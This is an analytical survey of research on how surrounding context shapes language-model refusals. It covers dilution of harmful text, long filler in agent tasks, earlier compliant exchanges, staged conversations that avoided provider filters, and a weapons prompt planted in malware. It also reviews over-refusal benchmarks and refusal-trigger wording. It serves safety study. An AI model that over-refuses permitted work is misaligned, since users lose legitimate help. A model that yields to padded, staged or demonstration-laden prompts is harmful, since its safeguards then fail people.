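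The diversity result also affects how to read the share experiment. Real documents seldom repeat one paragraph several times. If new harmful material triggers refusals more effectively than repetition does, raising the share with varied text might have produced an even larger fall than the researchers found.

The largest change came from telling the model to check the text for violations before starting. In their ordinary setup, Chu and colleagues told it only to carry out the task on the supplied text. With the check, the rate of harmful translations dropped below 0.05 on every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it fell from 1.00 to 0.277. On each model, the check's verdict matched the decision to translate or refuse in more than 93 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harmful material but do not always use that ability. Telling the models to skip the check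 raised the rate by 0.234 on GPT-4 Turbo but made little difference on the others, perhaps because they were not checking in the first place.

This conclusion is plausible, but the instruction to check also told the model to think and answer step by step, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. The test also used only hateful passages, so it can't show whether a model told to look for violations would also refuse to translate harmless text. Running the same instruction on the news segments would have measured over-refusal.

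In the post-writing task, the researchers also tested telling the models to use only the supplied passage instead of combining it with their own knowledge. This raised the harmful response rate by 0.319 on GPT-4 Turbo and 0.234 on Vicuna, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced no harmful responses either way. A model may be less likely to refuse when it reuses the user's words than when it composes its own, which would also explain why the models did so badly on translation in the main evaluation.

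### Asking models to find the harmful sentences

If models carry on when only a small share of the prompt is harmful, they may be failing to detect the harmful text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested detection directly by giving Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B a numbered list of sentences and asking for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from three labelled collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The prompts ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of each was harmful sentences. The researchers also varied where these sentences appeared and whether the harm was explicit or implicit, and built 128 random prompts for each setting.

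Recall is the fraction of the harmful sentences that the model lists, and precision is the fraction of the listed sentences that are harmful.

When the models judged sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many. Llama-3 marked 71 percent of the sentences in the hate-speech collection as hateful, although only 38 percent were, and it correctly flagged 89 percent of the hateful ones (its recall). When the sentences were in a long list, the models flagged a proportion much closer to the true one, but their recall was lower and they were often wrong about which sentences were harmful.

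Ghorbanpour and Fraser write in their abstract that performance peaks at a harmful share of 0.25 and declines when harmful content is very sparse or dominant. A reader could take this to mean that models get worse at finding harmful sentences once these make up half of the prompt. Their detailed results show the opposite. Precision and recall for harmful sentences both continued to improve up to the highest share tested, which was 0.50. (The abstract also gives the lowest share as 0.01, but the experiments start at 0.05.)

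Macro-F1 levels off or declines after the harmful share reaches 0.25. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for harmful sentences with the F1 for harmless ones. At higher harmful shares, the models got worse at identifying the harmless sentences, which lowered the average.

Macro-F1 can peak even when a model's behaviour does not change. An example is a hypothetical model that always catches 60 percent of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, tested on 1,000 sentences.

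| Harmful share | Precision | Recall | F1, harmful | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Of the three shares in the table, macro-F1 is highest at 0.25, as in the abstract, even though the model treats every sentence the same way at every share. A peak in macro-F1 is therefore not good evidence for Ghorbanpour and Fraser's suggestion that models have an implicit expectation of how common harmful content is, though the suggestion may be correct. Precision is no better as a sign of sensitivity, because it also rises with the share for this model. Recall would stay flat, so the rise in recall that Ghorbanpour and Fraser found does show that models detect a given harmful sentence less reliably when there are few other harmful sentences around it.

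Ghorbanpour and Fraser also kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, and both recall and precision fell. Each added sentence also made the prompt longer, and they found separately that recall falls with length, so this experiment alone doesn't isolate the effect of dilution, although they regard it as a clean test. Their experiment on the share of harmful text avoids this problem because it compared different shares at the same length. Together, the two experiments make a good case that dilution itself weakens detection, at least in models of this size. The researchers extended the share experiment to 30,000 tokens for Qwen2.5 and Mistral and found the same pattern.

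Explicit harm was easier to detect than implicit harm. Even when tested on single sentences from a balanced set of offensive language, Qwen2.5 detected 87 percent of the explicit ones and 59 percent of the implicit ones. The gap remained in prompts of 1,500 tokens. A test that uses only explicit harmful text may therefore make a model look more resistant to dilution than it would be with implicit harmful text.

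### Why the studies disagree about the end of the prompt

To test the effect of position, Ghorbanpour and Fraser put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of 1,500-token prompts with a harmful share of 25 percent. Llama-3 detected them most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. Qwen2.5 and Mistral showed broadly the same pattern, although Mistral was slightly better in the middle third than in the first on two of the three collections.

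In the translation experiment, by contrast, a harmful passage was relatively hard to get through at the end of the prompt. Differences between the models don't explain this contrast, because both studies include the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The two results would be hard to reconcile if both studies had measured how well a model detects harmful text.

The two studies measured different things. Chu and colleagues observed whether a model continued a task when nobody had mentioned harm. The model could stop if it reacted strongly enough to the text as a whole, without identifying the passage responsible. Ghorbanpour and Fraser told the models to look for harm and scored them on each sentence. A model that detected a problem near the end but wrote down the wrong sentence numbers would count as having missed it.

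The answer format may also have contributed. The models had to list sentence numbers in ascending order, which put harmful sentences from the last third at the end of the list. If a model tends to stop its list too early, it will mostly leave out those sentences, even if it detected them. Asking for the numbers in descending order would test this. The studies also used different amounts of harmful text. Chu and colleagues moved a single passage, while Ghorbanpour and Fraser filled most of one third of the prompt.

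The disagreement is therefore no reason to reject either result, but it limits what each can support. A model that fails to list a harmful sentence may still refuse a task involving that sentence, and a model that refuses may be unable to say what was wrong. Instructing the model to check for harm turned most translations into refusals, which is further evidence that a model's response when told to look for harm is a poor guide to its response without that instruction.

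The two studies agree about the effect of share. Models continue instead of refusing more often when the harmful part is small, and they find fewer of the harmful sentences when these are sparse. The studies also mostly agree that harmful text is easier to detect at the beginning than in the middle. Leading content therefore seems to have some influence, but neither study supports the idea that it alone decides the outcome.

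### Harm that no single part contains

All these experiments depend on being able to identify the harmful text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that models refuse much less often when they must infer a harmful purpose from scattered parts of a long prompt than when the prompt states it outright.

None of the four candidate rules can handle a prompt whose parts are harmless separately but harmful together, because each rule starts by scoring every part on its own. All the scores are close to zero, and so are their maximum and average, so the rules predict compliance in any order and at any length. Experiments also can't vary the harmful share or move the harmful segment, because no single part is harmful. A model can refuse correctly only if it works out the combined meaning of the parts and judges that. A test therefore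 has to compare whole prompts whose parts combine into something harmful with prompts built in the same way whose parts combine into something harmless.

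## Experiments that keep the request fixed and vary the context

These experiments keep a harmful request the same and change the text around it. An experimenter may surround the request with novel-length fiction, attach web pages on its subject, or place it after a conversation in which the assistant has already refused something. Any systematic change in the response must then come from the context, though not necessarily through the model's safety training.

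### Agent tasks with very long filler

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that an agent carries out by calling simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. They took the easiest version of each of the 44 tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool to call, so that poor planning would seldom explain a failure. They then inserted up to 200,000 tokens of other text, and in one case 800,000, just before or just after the task.

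The added text was random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. Some of these task descriptions are themselves harmful, so they are not strictly filler.

The main results are for random tokens added as filler after the task. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of the harmful tasks with no filler and nearly 40 percent with 200,000 tokens of it. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens, then more often as the prompt approached the model's maximum length. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80 percent of the tasks with no filler and a smaller share as filler was added.

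Grok's refusal rate fell, but only the direction of the change is safe to cite, because Hadeliya and colleagues give conflicting figures for its size. In their abstract, they put the rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10 percent. In their results section, they write that the rate halved, which would make it about 40 percent.

None of the four candidate rules predicts all of these results. The average rule fits Grok, and the maximum rule fits GPT-5. The rise on GPT-4.1-nano fits none of them, because text that scores zero for harmfulness can't raise a combined score. Random tokens might look suspicious in themselves, as random dictionary words did to the spam filters that Lowd and Meek tested. A simpler possibility is that many of the new refusals had little to do with harm.

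### Lost ability and refusals with other causes

Hadeliya and colleagues also ran benign tasks with the same filler, and performance on those fell sharply too. GPT-4.1-nano's score on benign tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent at 200,000 tokens, while its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level.

A rough calculation separates the effects of refusal and lost ability on the harmful-task score. If refusals rise from 5 to 40 percent, the model attempts 60 percent of tasks instead of 95 percent, which alone would leave 0.60/0.95, or 63 percent, of the original score. If the model also does the attempted tasks half as well, as the benign results suggest, about 32 percent remains, which is close to the threefold fall that Hadeliya and colleagues observed. The calculation is approximate because a refused task can earn partial credit and some of the benign failures may be refusals.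 Still, it suggests that loss of ability reduced harm at least as much as refusal did.

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell with longer prompts, but its score on benign tasks also fell, reaching zero at 200,000 tokens, with most of the drop between 50,000 and 100,000. An agent that can't complete a benign task is unlikely to complete a harmful one. Long prompts mostly made Grok unable to complete tasks in this test, so its refusal rate alone would overstate how dangerous it became.

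Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026) makes this suspicion more credible.

The experiment in *Prompt Design at Scale* used only harmless content. Five models received a long list of facts about an invented world, followed by questions that contained a false figure and asked whether it was right. Claude Haiku declined to answer none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6 percent of them at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 15.4 percent at 2,000 tokens to 78.8 percent at 512,000. The models almost never agreed with the false figure, but as the text grew, they more often replied that they had too little information, even though the text contained the answer. A scorer who counted every declined request as a safety refusal would have wrongly concluded that these models were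 very cautious.

A chat model usually refuses at the start of its reply, but an agent can call several tools before refusing. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal delayed if the model made at least one tool call before it. For example, an agent might run a harmful search and then decline to post the result. The benchmark gives credit for completed steps, so one run can count as a refusal and still add to the harm score. Delayed refusals were a small percentage of the total, but their proportion grew with the length of the context, especially on Grok 4 Fast. A model's behavior could therefore get worse while its refusal rate stays the same, if it now refuses only after doing part of the task.

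The comparison between models has weaknesses too. Hadeliya and colleagues reached most of the models through an intermediary service, so a provider's filter may have caused some refusals. They used GPT-4.1-nano to label refusals, but it missed GPT-5 refusals that offered a harmless alternative. They therefore used a stronger judge with stricter instructions for GPT-5, which makes its refusal rate hard to compare with the others.

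Filler placed after the task reduced the harm score faster than filler placed before it, on both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. But the harm score depends on ability as well as willingness. A model may score lower because it loses track of instructions given 100,000 tokens earlier, so this result is weak evidence about what a refusal depends on.

### Documents on the subject of the request

People rarely send prompts padded with random tokens. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subjects, averaging 5,424 words. It tested sixteen models, most of them now two years old, placing each instruction once before its document and once after it. Lu and colleagues counted a case as safe only if both responses were safe, then compared the percentage of safe cases with the percentage of safe responses to the instructions alone.

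Every model did worse with the documents. GPT-4o fell from 73.7 to 40.4 percent, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 89.9 to 77.7, and Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2 to 13.4.

These comparisons overstate the effect, because a model must respond safely in both orders to pass with a document but only once to pass without one. If the document had no effect, Claude 3.5 Haiku would be unsafe 10.1 percent of the time in each order, as it is with the instruction alone. In the worst case, where no instruction fails in both orders, it would pass only 100 − 2 × 10.1 = 79.8 percent of cases, just above the reported 77.7. The same calculation gives 47.4 percent for GPT-4o and 48.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The scoring rule therefore can't explain most of Llama's drop, but it could explain nearly all of Haiku's. The worst case is unlikely, since an instruction that fails in one order will often fail in the other. Reporting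 a separate rate for each order would remove the problem and show whether position mattered.

The baseline is also flawed because 361 of the 1,543 instructions ask for a summary or a rewrite. Without the document, a model may have nothing to summarise or rewrite, and its response may be safe for that reason alone.

Lu and colleagues also ran a smaller, more informative experiment on 400 of the cases. They paired each instruction with random words, a document on a different safety issue, or its own document, all of the same length. Two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models were all least safe with the instruction's own document, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. The differences between the three conditions were small on the Llama models.

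The document about drug trafficking made a refusal less likely than random words did, which the average rule doesn't easily explain. Under that rule, the document should make a refusal more likely, because it should score higher for harmfulness. Perhaps the document makes the instruction look like ordinary research, or perhaps it supplies material that makes a harmful response easier to write. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

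Lu and colleagues also varied the length of the related text, keeping the most relevant paragraphs at each length. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew longer. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little, although the instruction's share of the prompt kept shrinking. For those models, the presence of related text seems to matter more than its amount. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that the position of a harmful request within a long benign context also affects how often an attack succeeds.

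An agent's context grows as each tool call returns more material, so experimenters don't need to add filler. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reported that agents working with images and text more often failed to refuse as tool outputs accumulated. Inserting the original request and image again before the final answer reduced these failures, which the paper attributes partly to dilution of the original request. But repeating the request both increases its share of the context and places it next to the reply, so the improvement fits equally well with refusal depending on the last part of the prompt. Moving the request to the end without repeating it would help separate the two explanations.

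Accumulated text probably doesn't fully explain the change in refusal behaviour. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available to the model, before anyone tells the model to use it.

### Earlier exchanges as examples

Unlike a pasted document, a conversation history includes the assistant's own apparent behaviour. If the assistant has answered every earlier question, a model may continue the pattern. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested which earlier answers have this effect. They built histories from two kinds of exchange, in which the assistant either answers a benign request or complies with a harmful one. Each history ended with a new harmful request, drawn from a pool of 1,404.

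Let *b* be the number of benign examples and *h* the number of harmful ones. Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about the probability that the model complies with the final request.

- Under the total-count hypothesis, the probability depends only on *b* + *h*. The model learns that the assistant complies, whatever the request.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, it depends only on *h*. Benign examples are uninformative, because the model would have answered those requests anyway.
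- Under the joint-count hypothesis, it depends on *b* and *h* separately, and benign examples may push compliance up or down.

Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis by keeping the total number of examples fixed and varying the fraction that were harmful. Compliance generally rose with that fraction on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, which rules out the hypothesis for those models. The examples had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Dai and Patel reject the hypothesis for this model too, but the evidence is weak because the differences were not significant at any total when the benign examples were harmless rewrites of harmful requests.

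They then kept *h* fixed, varied *b*, and fitted a logistic regression:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁ log(*h* + 1) + β₂ log(*b* + 1)

Here *P* is the probability of compliance, and *P*/(1 − *P*) is the odds. Adding *b* benign examples multiplies the odds of compliance by (*b* + 1) raised to the power β₂, so benign examples make no difference if β₂ is zero. The last column of the table applies this formula to 32 benign examples.

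| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |

If the harmful examples alone brought Llama to 50 percent compliance, adding 32 benign ones would lower that to about 35 percent. The effect on GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant but too small to matter much. If its compliance started at 10 percent, the same addition would raise it to about 11 percent.

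Dai and Patel call the negative effect "dilution", which can be confusing because people usually worry that dilution makes a refusal less likely. In their experiment, benign examples make a refusal more likely by weakening the influence of the harmful examples. The two findings don't conflict, because the model reacts to a hateful passage in a document but treats a harmful exchange in the history as a precedent to follow.

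Benign examples can even more than offset the effect of harmful ones. After 48 benign and 16 harmful examples, Llama complied about 10 percentage points less often than with no history. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce the model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant. That may be right, and the trends were similar with benign examples from other sources. But each added example also lengthened the conversation, and they did not test neutral text of the same length.

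The effect of benign examples also changed during training. OLMo's developers publish the model at several training stages. After supervised fine-tuning alone, its β₂ was +0.092, so benign examples made harmful compliance more likely. After direct preference optimization it was −0.011 and no longer significant, and it stayed there after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Dai and Patel call preference optimization "the critical training stage" in their abstract, but their evidence is one sequence of checkpoints from one developer, so it is safer to conclude only that the change coincided with that stage in OLMo.

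The order of the examples also affected compliance. With equal numbers of benign and harmful examples, every model except GPT-OSS-20B complied most often when the harmful ones came last. Compliance was higher with harmful examples last than with them first by 35 points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. Harmful examples in the middle had about as little effect as those at the start. Recent examples evidently affect compliance more than the opening of the conversation does, which is further evidence against a rule based on leading content.

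### After an earlier refusal or acceptance

If precedent matters, a single refusal in the history might make a model more cautious. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Request, Different Boundary* with 3R-Bench, a set of 150 real questions from a computer security forum. They wrote histories in which the user asks a question twice and the assistant refuses both times or accepts both times. The evaluated model did not produce these replies. The user then asks the question a third time in the same words.

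The table gives the number of compliant responses to 50 ambiguous questions, for which either help or caution could be reasonable.

| Model | Asked directly | After refusals | After acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 37 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 39 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 24 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 21 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33 | 20 | 36 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33 | 25 | 44 |
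| GLM-5 | 38 | 19 | 47 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 48 | 46 | 50 |
| All models | 301 of 400 | 231 of 400 | 324 of 400 |

Refusals in the history lowered compliance on all eight models, by 17.5 points overall (95 percent interval 12.0 to 23.0). Acceptances raised it by 5.75 points. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller set with several responses per question, the effect of refusals remained, but the increase from acceptances disappeared.

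The lost compliance more often became what Yang and colleagues call bounded assistance, a useful answer that holds back the operational detail, than outright refusal. Bounded assistance rose from 76 to 128, while refusals rose from 9 to 35. Even after two refusals, the models still complied in 397 of 400 cases on 50 plainly benign questions, so they had not become cautious about everything.

Some of this caution may be sensible, since repeating a question after two refusals is weak evidence about the user's intent. In a further test of 20 of the ambiguous questions, compliance was 42 percent after refusals, 68 percent after the assistant had answered an unrelated question about resetting a password, and 77 percent after it had accepted the same question. Answering an unrelated question was enough to produce most of the 35-point gap. But without a history in which the assistant refuses something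 unrelated, we can't separate the effect of the refusal from that of the user's persistence.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tests the effect of an earlier refusal, using real refusals instead of invented ones. Nine models in commercial use in August 2026 answered 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution. In one condition, each model first received an extreme request on another subject, which it usually refused. Compliance with the later question then rose by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5, but fell by 11.8 to 30.5 points on five other models, with the largest fall on Claude Haiku 4.5. An earlier refusal therefore has no single effect across models, and the result for one Claude model does not predict the result for another.

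Jordan also put an ordinary factual question about the same institutions before the request. This is close to a B+H prompt spread over two turns, and it lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 29.8 percent to 0.3 percent. Under the first-part rule, compliance should have risen. But the questions the models refused were mild, and refusing them is arguably over-refusal, so the result may not carry over to requests for dangerous help.

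Changing what a request asked for affected refusals much more than any change to the conversation before it. Jordan took 265 requests that models sometimes refused, all for usable material such as instructions or code, and used a model to rewrite them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on every try.

When a current commercial model appears to refuse a request, the provider's filter may have blocked it. Yang and colleagues tested longer conversations that worked through a task in stages before asking for another version of the result. Overall compliance fell from 74 to 57 percent, but it rose on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. On those two models, the provider's filter had blocked 29 of the 150 direct requests but none of the conversations, so compliance may have risen only because the filter didn't intervene.

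Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, saw a similar shift with GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 security tasks, each with three stages of increasing risk. They ran the stages once as separate conversations and once as a single continuous conversation. Total refusals barely changed, from 44 to 41, but the model's own refusals rose from 1 to 6 while the filter's fell from 43 to 35. This was a single run, so the shift could be due to chance.

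## Experiments that add harmful-sounding text to benign requests

The reverse test starts with a harmless request that a model answers. An experimenter adds alarming text that does not change what the user wants, such as the word "bomb" at the end of a question about baking bread, and checks whether the model now refuses. If refusal depended only on what the user asks for, the model would still answer.

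A rise in refusals counts as over-refusal only if the added text is irrelevant, like a stray word after a baking question.

### Benchmarks of over-refusal

The first benchmarks used standalone prompts, with no added text. Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest (2024) by hand. It has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and contrasting prompts that are unsafe. Cui and colleagues (2025) automatically generated the 80,000 prompts in OR-Bench, including a hard set of 1,319.

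Jordan ran these tests on six models in August 2026, along with the newer FalseReject and a set of harmful requests called StrongREJECT. Each model answered each prompt once, and a reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it a refusal. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
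|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

XSTest is now too easy to show differences between these models, but over-refusal persists. The table also understates how often users of Opus 5 would be refused, because it counts only refusals that the model wrote. Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused.

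These benchmarks can't show which words caused a refusal, because the alarming wording is part of the request and there is no version without it.

### Alarming words and harmful content

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separated the effects of alarming words and harmful content by sorting existing prompts into four groups of 120: harmful requests containing words from a fixed list of alarming terms, harmful requests without those words, benign requests that sound harmful, and plain benign requests. In a logistic regression, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12) and alarming wording by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). Refusal therefore seems to depend mainly on content, with a sizeable extra effect from wording, although the groups came from different datasets and other differences in style may have contributed.

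Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, used an internal measurement to rank 71,583 words by how far each pushed the small model Qwen3.5-4B towards refusal. They then added the ten highest-ranked words, one at a time, to 20 benign prompts that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words (95 percent interval 28 to 47).

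That figure is close to a worst case. Most of the top-ranked words are sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes, while "bomb" reaches only the 70th percentile on prompts of this kind. In 98.6 percent of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. It may therefore have misread the request and refused that misreading, rather than ignoring the request and reacting to a word.

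To test position, Zhang and colleagues inserted a harmful word into 321 harmful prompts that the same model often answered. Refusals rose by 32 points with the word at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. Harmful passages in the translation experiments also had less effect in the middle. A similar test on benign prompts would be more useful here.

They also took benign OR-Bench prompts that models refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Since the meaning stayed the same, the wording alone must explain these changes.

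### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusal

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (March 2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues proposed an explanation based on training data. One of their example prompts asks for help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal. The model may therefore also associate "Can you help me" and "create a video" with refusing. Xue and colleagues call such harmless wording a refusal trigger.

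To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and rewrite the prompt to keep only those events. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten prompt, they repeated the extraction. GPT-4o also produced three looser versions of each trigger. The first only paraphrased it, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop any number of elements.

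Xue and colleagues then trained models to minimise

α × (loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on benign prompts paired with answers).

The experiment started with a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had been largely removed. The model refused 3.6 percent of the triggers before training and 71.4 percent after training with α = 0.2. For the loosest versions, the rate rose from 2.0 to 45.4 percent. The model refused harmless prompts more often when they were closer to the harmful training prompts. With α = 1, it refused 100 percent of the triggers and 96.4 percent of the loosest versions, but its training included no benign examples, and it had probably learned to refuse almost everything.

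The results for Llama 2 are harder to interpret because, even before the extra training, it refused 22.2 percent of the triggers and only 3.2 percent of the loosest versions. It may have learned similar triggers when Meta trained it to refuse, or the looser versions may sound more innocent.

The remedy is to use the triggers, paired with helpful answers, as the benign training data. Developers often use general instructions instead, such as those in the Alpaca dataset. These differ from harmful prompts in subject and phrasing as well as in harm, so a model can learn to tell the two apart by any of these differences. A trigger shares most of its wording with a harmful prompt, so the main difference left to learn is the harm.

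The next table averages the results over five sets of benign requests and three sets of harmful ones. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Benign refused: before | Alpaca | Triggers | Harmful not refused: before | Alpaca | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, supervised | 6.5 | 89.6 | 28.5 | 83.4 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | 3.9 | 67.5 | 28.5 | 85.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
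| Llama 2, supervised with prefilled replies | 13.8 | 57.3 | 22.2 | 48.7 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 6.5 | 34.9 | 16.2 | 83.4 | 2.8 | 13.3 |

Compared with Alpaca, the triggers cut refusals of benign requests by more than half, but a somewhat larger share of harmful requests got through. These averages are safer to use than Xue and colleagues' summary score, which does not match their own definition and has two different values (89.95 and 70.72) for the same untrained Llama 3.

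They also write that their method brings refusals of benign requests below the level before training. Their detailed results contradict this, since refusals were higher than before in 16 of 20 comparisons and lower in only two. The retrained models still refused 52 to 59 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 5 to 17 percent before training. The method therefore limits the over-refusal that safety training adds, but much of it remains on the prompts that sound most alarming.

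The comparison with Alpaca may also make the remedy look better than it is. After supervised training with Alpaca, Llama 3 refused 96 percent of school mathematics problems. Commercial assistants do not behave like this, so a developer's own mixture of benign data would presumably be a stronger baseline. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that Jordan found unreliable. This method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, while the judges put it at 20.9 percent.

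A further experiment gives better support for the explanation. When the team trained Llama 3 on the second and third looser versions of the triggers, its refusals of ordinary requests from the Koala dataset rose from 21.1 percent to 54.6 and 60.3 percent, respectively. On one test set, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse fell from 8.0 percent to 3.5 and 4.2 percent. Closeness to the harmful prompts seems to matter more than the number of examples, because the triggers supplied only 248 and Alpaca about 22,000.

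### Statements of purpose and authority

*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, an online post, describes a small experiment on the effect of stating a legitimate purpose. The author asked four models to rewrite harmful requests, together with their context, as safe paraphrases of the same length and technical level. The test used 100 items and three runs. Adding "for AI safety research" increased refusals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave degraded or partial answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, did the task.

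The result is suggestive at most. All four models are now old, and repeating the same 100 items three times reduces random noise without adding new cases. Every prompt also contained a harmful request to rewrite, so the phrase was not the only possible cause of concern. Testing other phrases, such as "for a school newsletter", would show whether the mention of AI safety mattered or whether any stated purpose has this effect.

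Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found a similar pattern in 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in defending computer systems. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8 percent of prompts that stated authorisation, such as by saying the user was on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the others. Some of this difference may have arisen because students mentioned authorisation mostly when asking for something sensitive. But when the researchers reworded the same prompts to remove the statement, refusals fell to 13.7 percent, so the statement itself probably had some effect.

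They suggest that such statements either mark a request as sensitive or resemble the false claims people make in jailbreaks. If the second explanation is right, a claim of authority is a kind of refusal trigger. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding words they had expected to reduce refusals, including terms for authorisation and education, did not do so.

Campbell and colleagues found that models refused prompts with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times as often as other prompts (30.5 against 11.2 percent). The prompts were not matched pairs, although the paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, and a student who mentions a payload may want a different kind of help from one who doesn't. The paper's own analysis suggests that vocabulary explains little by itself. A predictor of refusal that used only the attack terms and statements of authorisation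 scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827.

They also report a 50 percent refusal rate for prompts that had both attack terms and a statement of authorisation. Their published rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

### Harmful text in retrieved documents and quotations

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the prompt, where the user may never see them. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired benign questions with three, five or seven passages, in mixes ranging from all harmless to all harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 percent of the benign questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 percent.

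Llama's refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages. Going from three passages to seven in the same pattern produced about 20 to 25 percent more refusals. The average rule does not predict this, because a set of only harmful passages is 100 percent harmful at either length. As with the varied hateful passages in the translation experiments, more passages may give the model more chances to react to one.

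The judge may have counted some replies as indirect refusals when they only said that the supplied passages didn't contain the answer. The prompt told the model to use only those passages, and harmful passages may not answer a benign question. Qwen's low refusal rate under the same instruction is some evidence against this explanation, but a test with irrelevant harmless passages would settle it.

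Attackers can also exploit over-refusal. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that they could use false alarms in safeguards to block legitimate users' requests. In August 2026, Markovic reported an attempt to disrupt AI analysis of a malicious program by putting an irrelevant request about weapons in it (*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*). Refusing is not always the safe choice, because an analysis tool that refuses in such a case may leave the program unexamined.

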